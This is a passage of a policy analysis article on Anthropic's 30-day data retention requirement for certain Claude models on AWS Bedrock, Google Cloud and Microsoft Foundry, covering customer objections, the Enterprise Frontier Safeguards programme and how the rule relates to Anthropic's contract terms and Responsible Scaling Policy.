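These are good reasons to store traffic for some time, though they don't explain why Anthropic chose 30 days. The rule covers only the six models listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*: the Fable and Mythos versions of Claude 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Customers of other Claude models keep their existing settings, and nothing changed for consumer accounts because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

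### What changed on each cloud

**Amazon Bedrock** changed the most, though it later reversed part of the change. AWS created a data retention setting with several modes. Fable 5 initially worked only in "provider_data_share" mode, which allowed AWS to store a customer's traffic and share it with Anthropic. In any other mode, the model appeared as unavailable. Customers could opt in for a single project, and AWS said this would not expose their use of other models. If Fable 5 declined a request and Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, AWS would not keep the Opus answer or share it with Anthropic.

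In its launch post, AWS warned customers who opted in that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Before the new mode, model developers had never seen Bedrock customers' prompts, and many companies had approved Bedrock on that basis. In a shorter notice that month, AWS (2026) still told customers that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure". This was probably a standard description of the service that AWS had not updated for the new model.

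By 1 September, when Fable 5.1 came out, AWS had introduced a different mode, "aws_review", in which AWS alone handles storage and review. AWS now calls the older mode "legacy" and says that Bedrock does not share content with model developers today. It is unclear whether any prompts reached Anthropic in June, but there was little time for that because Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models on 12 June to comply with a US export control directive.

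**Google Cloud** asks customers to agree to two things. The first is its *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, a contract that lets Google store prompts and answers outside the customer's account for up to 30 days and review them, using human reviewers if necessary. Google had such a contract before Anthropic's rule took effect, with a 60-day limit in the version dated 27 May. Resellers must impose equivalent obligations on their own customers and give Google the right to enforce them.

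The second is sharing with Anthropic, which Google Cloud describes as a tamper-proof log sent to the developer's trust and safety team in real time. Customers who use Google's strictest network controls, which stop data from leaving a defined perimeter, must file a support request to turn on sharing. Anthropic's help page, however, says that retained data "stays in GCP", meaning Google's cloud. Both descriptions could be accurate if Google keeps the stored copy and Anthropic only examines a live feed, but a customer's lawyer would want to know which company holds which data.

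Microsoft Foundry needed less rebuilding because Anthropic runs Claude there. According to an answer posted on Microsoft's support forum before the rule, Anthropic's policies governed Claude's data, and the zero-retention guarantees for OpenAI's models on Azure did not apply to Claude. A Foundry customer with zero data retention now has to create a separate Azure subscription for the Covered Models.

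The table shows the standard arrangements for Fable 5, without the later exemptions.

| Route | What a zero-retention customer must do | Who stores the traffic | Who may review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API and Claude Platform on AWS | Turn on retention for a workspace | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Bedrock, June 2026 | Allow sharing with Anthropic | AWS, with sharing permitted | Anthropic |
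| Bedrock, since September 2026 at the latest | Allow review by AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Accept Google's addendum and allow sharing with Anthropic | Google | Google and Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Use a separate Azure subscription | Not stated in the retention rule | Anthropic (inferred) |

Anthropic kept the storage requirement on Bedrock but gave up its own review of the traffic. AWS should still be able to detect patterns within Bedrock, but Anthropic can connect them with activity on its own API only if AWS shares what it finds.

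### What regulated customers objected to

The strongest objections came from customers who had chosen Bedrock because the developer could not see their data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, who argued that AWS had given up Bedrock's value as a neutral intermediary between companies and model developers, leaving it as "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

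Some of the problems were legal. Sharing customer data with Anthropic made it a sub-processor, a company that handles personal data for another processor, in this case the cloud provider. Regulated customers would have to amend contracts, update their lists of sub-processors and reconsider their legal basis for each use of the model. American healthcare organisations need a specific agreement with any company that handles patient data for them. One commenter had such an agreement with AWS and asked whether Anthropic would offer one for data that came through Bedrock.

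European customers were also concerned that US authorities can demand data from American companies under the CLOUD Act. AWS customers already faced this risk because AWS is American too, but the rule added to it, since authorities cannot obtain prompts that nobody has kept. One German practitioner called the rule "a deal breaker".

Farris also criticised how AWS introduced the setting. AWS released it at the same time as the models, without warning security teams in advance, and gave little prominence to the control that lets a company block sharing across all its accounts. AWS also recorded changes to the setting in a different activity log from ordinary Bedrock events, so a company's existing alerts could miss them.

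Microsoft announced Fable 5's availability in Foundry and in GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, but kept the model out of the versions of Copilot that its own employees use. Microsoft's lawyers were still examining the retention requirement, according to the Free Press Journal.

Anthropic promised to delete data after 30 days "in almost all cases". It names two exceptions, content that its safety systems have flagged and data that it must keep by law, but gives no maximum period for either. A commenter in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a forum discussion started by the user lebovic, also objected to this wording and took it to mean that Anthropic could keep data for as long as it liked. That reading goes too far, because the exceptions cover only those two kinds of data.

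Some of these objections no longer apply. The change to review by AWS removed most of the sub-processor problem on Bedrock, but not on Google Cloud, where customers must still share traffic with Anthropic. It also doesn't help a bank or law firm that cannot let any outsider read its documents.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September Anthropic announced a programme for those customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it designed the programme with more than 100 customers and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its discussions included every US bank that regulators consider systemically important worldwide. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic claims the protections are equivalent to zero data retention but still let the company police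 malicious use.

The traffic is still stored, but in the customer's cloud account, for example in an Amazon S3 bucket, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems examine a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. Warnings go to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the content. Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for the programme, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

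Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's security team has to review the warnings. A bank has good reason to do this well when a warning is about an intruder or a rogue employee. The design is weaker if the customer is the attacker or ignores its warnings. Checking which customers are eligible reduces that risk. Anthropic has not explained whether its systems can connect activity across customers whose logs are in separate accounts, or when it would act on a warning that a customer has dismissed.

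Google uses a similar design for one of its own models. For the version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer cyber restrictions, Google Cloud stores logs in the customer's environment for up to 30 days, and customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from human review.

#### How far the rollout has got

While the programme is being built, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. Anthropic limits this mainly to customers' internal business applications, although some products built on Claude may extend it to their own eligible customers. Anthropic's usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, for example in response to misuse. On Bedrock, the exemption lasts until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. After that, AWS will again store all Fable traffic for up to 30 days.

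The permanent version does not appear to be widely available yet. Anthropic aimed to release it widely "later this fall". In early November AWS still described customer-owned storage and customer-managed keys as plans, and in late November Anthropic's list of Covered Models still described the programme's rollout as being in the future. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, Anthropic's application page for companies, describes a phased rollout in which applying does not guarantee access. Some customers may already have parts of it. If the storage option is not ready by the end of December and AWS does not extend the exemption, eligible Bedrock customers will have to accept ordinary retention or return to an older model.

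The CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. The rule still applies to customers without an exemption, and the exemption Anthropic describes covers Fable models, not Mythos.

### A rule in the contract

The rule's legal basis is Section F of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which are part of its contracts with business customers. Under Section F, the customer agrees that Anthropic "may retain and perform safety reviews on" its traffic with Covered Models, and this overrides any earlier promise of zero data retention. A second clause applies this to Bedrock and Google's cloud. In an earlier version of the terms, which had no Section F, Anthropic said its technology gave it no access to customers' content on either cloud. Anthropic has since made that statement subject to the new clause.

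Google Cloud and AWS also treat the rule as a commercial condition, and neither refers to a safety framework. Google Cloud tells customers to turn on sharing "as required by Section F". AWS says the developer requires human review "as a condition of access" to the model.

Anthropic designates Covered Models when they "cross capability thresholds that warrant additional safeguards". This definition is the closest it comes to the language of a safety framework. But Anthropic does not say that these are the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the two sets don't match, since its examples of relevant abilities include software engineering and cybersecurity, while the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The help pages, Section F and the September announcement do not mention the policy.

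Which document contains a safeguard matters because Section F binds the customer, while a commitment in a safety framework binds Anthropic. Section F lets Anthropic store and review traffic but doesn't require it to, so Anthropic can waive the rule for anyone, as it did in September. If it stopped all monitoring on Bedrock, customers would have no reason to complain, and the public is not a party to the contract. To drop a framework commitment, Anthropic would have to change the published text or break the commitment, and if it were in the framework Anthropic uses to comply with California law, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty.

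However, Anthropic's policy could not have given it the right to keep a bank's prompts, and AWS could not have enforced that policy by blocking requests from customers who had not opted in. A framework that required monitoring on partner clouds would still need contract terms like Section F to put the requirement into effect.

### Whether Anthropic could have dropped the rule

The 30-day minimum in the 2023 version of the policy would have prevented Anthropic from waiving storage for a model at ASL-3. That version also let customers hold the records themselves, an option that closely resembles Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. But Anthropic removed the minimum in 2024, and the current version, 3.4, does not restore it.

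The closest commitment in version 3.4 is to keep protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as those of 2025. Those protections included monitoring in every environment, within the limits of each customer's privacy and retention terms. A return to zero data retention on Bedrock would therefore restore conditions Anthropic accepted in 2025. The commitment more clearly covers the real-time classifiers, which Anthropic has kept running for exempt customers.

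Two other duties could still have made the retention rule harder to drop. If Anthropic had described 30-day retention in a Risk Report, the policy's rule on departures from those reports would have applied. Anthropic also could not have kept telling the public that the retention rule applied on every platform once it no longer did. Both duties would mainly have forced Anthropic to be open about the change. As the policy is worded, Anthropic could probably have dropped the retention rule on partner clouds, or never introduced it there, without breaching the policy.

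### Whether the rule shows that the policy covers partner clouds

Anthropic's conduct is some evidence that it reads its policy as treating a sale on Bedrock as its own deployment and misuse there as its own responsibility. It wrote of the Covered Model rules that "these policies follow the model", and it applied them to third-party clouds from the first day, even though the retention rule undermined one of Bedrock's main attractions and put off customers Anthropic wanted. If version 3.4 requires Anthropic to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, that would also give it a reason to want records from everywhere the model is sold.

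The evidence that the policy did not require the rule is more specific. Anthropic had other reasons to act, including cyberattacks, which the policy's thresholds do not cover, and the theft of its customers' credentials. When it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it did not impose a 30-day minimum, so it evidently did not think that reaching the biological weapons threshold required one. In September it exempted some customers from the 2026 rule without suggesting that the policy restricted such exemptions.

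On Google Cloud, part of the requirement comes from Google. Its addendum also applies to several of OpenAI's models, so Google would presumably want to store traffic regardless of Anthropic's policy. On Bedrock, AWS stores all traffic for the Fable models, but for most OpenAI models it stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. This difference suggests that the stricter rule came from Anthropic, though not necessarily from its policy.

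Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy seems to cover models sold openly on partner clouds because of its wording about publicly deployed models. The retention rule adds little support for that reading, since a company can do more than its policy requires, and Anthropic appears to have done so here.

The rule is better evidence of what developers can do in practice. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say little in their current frameworks about how a host would apply their safeguards. One possible excuse is that a developer cannot dictate terms to a much larger cloud company, but Anthropic had its storage requirement in place on three such companies' clouds the day it launched the model. It had to compromise on who reads the traffic at AWS, and then on whether some customers' traffic is stored at all, but it could have written the negotiated terms into its policy.
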